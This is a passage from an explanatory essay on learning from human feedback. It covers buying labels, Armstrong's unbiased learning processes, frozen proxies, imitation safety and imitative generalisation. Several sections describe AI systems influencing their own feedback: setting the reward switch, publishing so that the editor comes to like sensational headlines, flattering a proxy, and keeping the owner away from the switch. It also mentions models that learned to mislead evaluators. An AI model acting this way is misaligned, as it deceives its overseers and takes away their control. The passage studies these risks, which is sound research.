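Using a proxy raises a further question of fairness, because it predicts some people better than others. If the newspaper has AI labels for everyone and money for a few human ones, it has to decide whom to ask. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, make this choice explicit. They define the quality of a person's labels as 1 minus the average squared error, where a purchased label has no error. The value of buying one more label is then roughly

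expected error removed × the person's priority × (current quality + 0.5)^(ρ − 1).

The developer sets the priorities and the number ρ. At ρ = 1, a person's current quality doesn't affect how much an improvement counts. At ρ = −5, the same improvement counts about 1.8 times as much for someone at 0.77 as for someone at 0.90. The proxy's errors are unknown before the labels are bought, so the method estimates them from the gap between the proxy's prediction and the average prediction of three larger models. It then repeatedly buys the label with the highest estimated value. Ding and colleagues prove that this maximises their measure of overall welfare, as long as the estimates stay fixed.

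In the main experiments, the method took 20 per cent of the labels from the human teacher and the rest from the proxy, a model with 4 billion parameters. It gave double priority to a random tenth of the people and set ρ to −5. A learner trained on the mixture recovered 75 to 86 per cent of the average gap between training on AI labels alone and training on correct labels alone, compared with 50 to 59 per cent for the best existing method. The absolute lead was small, at 0.3 to 0.5 points on a 100-point scale.

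Priorities strongly affected the purchased data. With ρ at 1, doubling the priority of a chosen tenth of the population sent more than a third of the budget to that group and raised the quality of its labels by 9 to 10 points. With ρ at −5, the same doubling still raised the group's label quality by about 4 points and lowered label quality across the whole population by at most 0.2 points. But much of this effect disappeared in training. In the two datasets where Ding and colleagues compared four settings, the trained learners differed by at most 0.13 points on any measure. Choosing labels that corrected large errors affected the learner more than deciding whom to favour.

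The experiments used written profiles instead of real people, the preferences in the training experiments were synthetic, and requesting a label meant revealing an answer already in the dataset. Thirteen human raters ranked some of the learners' answers by how well they suited the profiles. On average, the method ranked about the same as training on all the correct labels, but it came first less often, 27 per cent of the time against 38. The method depends on the larger models detecting the proxy's errors. If all the models make the same errors about a group, the estimated error is low and the method requests few labels from that group.

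### When the learner influences the feedback

All these methods assume that people's preferences are there to be discovered, but a system that acts in the world may be able to change the evidence about them. In Stuart Armstrong's example, the owner of a household robot uses a switch to choose whether it should cook or tidy, and the robot assigns each choice a probability of 50 per cent. If the robot receives a reward of 10 for cooking and 4 for tidying, its expected reward is 7 if it waits for the owner to choose and 10 if it sets the switch to "cook" itself.

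In *Why we want unbiased learning processes*, Armstrong calls a learning process unbiased if nothing the system does can change the expected probability that each reward is the correct one. The system can still learn. For example, the robot gives each task a 50 per cent probability before it looks at the switch and gives one of them 100 per cent afterwards, but it cannot predict which. A process that learns about fixed external facts is unbiased, but the robot's process is biased because it can raise the probability of cooking from 50 to 100 per cent by moving the switch.

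A biased process can lead a system to choose an action that is worse under every reward it might have. This is a newspaper version of an example from the comments on Armstrong's post:

| | Ask the editor first | Publish without asking |
|---|---|---|
| If she likes sensational headlines | 7 | 5 |
| If she dislikes them | 1 | −1 |

Asking is better in both rows. But suppose she would say no if asked, whereas if the system published first, she would see the sales figures and come to like such headlines. The system then compares the 1 point it would get for asking with the 5 for publishing, and it publishes.

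Being unbiased is not enough to make a system safe. If the owner is an hour away, the robot could toss a coin now and set the switch accordingly, gaining an hour of work. Each task keeps its 50 per cent chance, so the process is unbiased by Armstrong's definition, even though the owner no longer chooses the task.

One comment proposed that the system act on its current estimate of the reward and update that estimate only afterwards. Freezing the proxy before training has this effect. While the newspaper's proxy is fixed, no summary can change how the proxy scores the next one, so the learner gains nothing in that round by changing the editor's mind.

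Freezing the proxy does not stop it from rewarding influence that it already rewards. If it learned from an editor who responds to flattery, the learner can still raise its score by flattering. The models that learned to mislead human evaluators had trained on proxies, not on those evaluators' verdicts. A frozen proxy also becomes less accurate as the summaries change, so the newspaper eventually has to collect new labels. By then, the learner's summaries may have changed the editor's taste. A system that plans far enough ahead has another reason to interfere. If it is currently rewarded for cooking, it can earn more reward by keeping the owner away from the switch.

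### Staying close to a human

An imitator doesn't need to separate the editor's values from her mistakes, since it copies both. The forum post *Just Imitate Humans?* and the discussion below it consider whether imitation could be a safe way to build capable systems. The basic argument for its safety is that a good imitator does roughly what people would do, and ordinary people seldom try to do anything catastrophic. Small copying errors need not be dangerous either, because someone with slightly different values from the editor is still recognisably human. The imitator could also ask real people for help when it is unsure, like the conservative imitator described earlier.

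The best-of-16 method shows what it costs to go beyond imitation. The chosen draft can be of a certain kind only if at least one of the 16 is. If the imitator would write something disastrous once in a million drafts, the chosen draft is disastrous at most 16 times in a million, however bad the proxy is. With the proxy from that example, whose scores had a correlation of 0.6 with quality, the expected gain and the limit on the risk grow together:

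| Drafts | Expected gain (standard deviations) | Highest possible risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 in a million |
| 16 | 1.06 | 16 in a million |
| 1,000 | 1.94 | 1,000 in a million |

A limit on KL divergence is much weaker protection. Choosing the best of 16 drafts gives a divergence of about 1.8. A policy trained with that divergence as its only limit could produce the one-in-a-million disaster about one time in six, because the limit applies to the average change, not to the change in each kind of output. The newspaper's KL penalty would therefore not guarantee human-like behaviour, even if training began from a perfect imitator.

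Critics doubt that a trained imitator would be as harmless as the people it copies. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) respond to six arguments that an advanced imitator could cause human extinction, most of which involve a subroutine inside it. One argument, from the AI researcher David Krueger, is that planning well may be simpler to learn than planning with human limits, so training might produce a superhuman planner before it learns those limits. The reply in the forum discussion was that such a planner would behave in ways that people never do, so the training data would quickly rule it out. Krueger thought this was a very good argument but was unsure how decisive it was. A neural network may learn to plan in one sudden step and learn the human limits only later, which would leave a dangerous period in between. This dispute is about how networks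 learn, so an argument about ideal prediction cannot settle it.

Imitation also limits capability. To fool or defeat people, a planner needs to model only what matters to its goal, while an imitator may also have to reproduce irrelevant details, such as memories and quirks of physiology. A less cautious developer might therefore build a dangerous planner before anyone had built a useful imitator. Defenders of imitation reply that outwitting people requires a detailed model of how they reason, and that an imitator has to model people only in the situations it will face. But an imitator still has few examples to learn from when a task is new to people. If nobody had ever played Go, there would be no games to copy, but AlphaZero could still learn by playing against itself.

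People are not always safe either. One worry in the discussion is that they may behave badly in extreme or unfamiliar circumstances, and an imitator would do the same. Running thousands of fast copies of the editor, some of which might work out that they are copies, would be such a circumstance. Even in ordinary conditions, every copy would give her home town its extra 6 points.

### Letting the human do the generalising

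Imitative generalisation is meant to use more knowledge than the human has while keeping human judgement in control. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* explains it with photographs of dogs. Every husky in the labelled photographs stands on snow, but some in the new ones stand on grass. A network could fit the labelled photographs perfectly by learning that white pixels at the bottom of a picture mean "husky". A person would find that rule absurd, even without knowing the breed.

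At the newspaper, almost all the long summaries among the editor's 200 might have contained unsupported claims. "Mark down long summaries" and "mark down unsupported claims" would then fit her grades about equally well. The method searches for written instructions, z, that maximise

log P(z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z).

P(z) is how plausible she finds the instructions, and the sum measures how well they account for the known labels y of the cases x. If she finds the second instruction 1,000 times as plausible as the first, it leads by log 1,000, or 6.9. The procedure is:

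1. People judge how plausible various instructions are, and which labels they would give if they followed them. Models learn to predict both judgements.
2. A search uses these models to find the best instructions. People keep supplying new judgements as the search reaches new kinds of instruction.
3. People use the winning instructions to label a sample of the new cases.
4. A model trains on these labels and handles the remaining new cases.

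In the third step, people extend the pattern from old cases to new ones, so no model has to do this by itself. They use instructions that may contain more than they could have worked out from the examples. Ye and Benton's search for rubrics resembles the second step, but it selected rubrics by how well they agreed with the expert's scores, without checking whether a person found them plausible.

The post calls the method "more of a research proposal than an algorithm". Instructions that captured everything a vision model has learned would be extremely long, and some knowledge, perhaps about how proteins fold, may not fit into words. One alternative is to make z a neural network with notes on what its parts do. Someone then has to check that the notes are true, because a part labelled "husky" might detect snow instead.

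The method also depends on two new proxies, one for what people find plausible and one for how they apply instructions. A strong search could find instructions that score too high on these proxies, so the second step needs fresh human judgements. If the teacher is scarce, those judgements could use up her budget before she labels any new cases. And if the editor found "favour stories from the home town" plausible, nothing in the search would rule it out.
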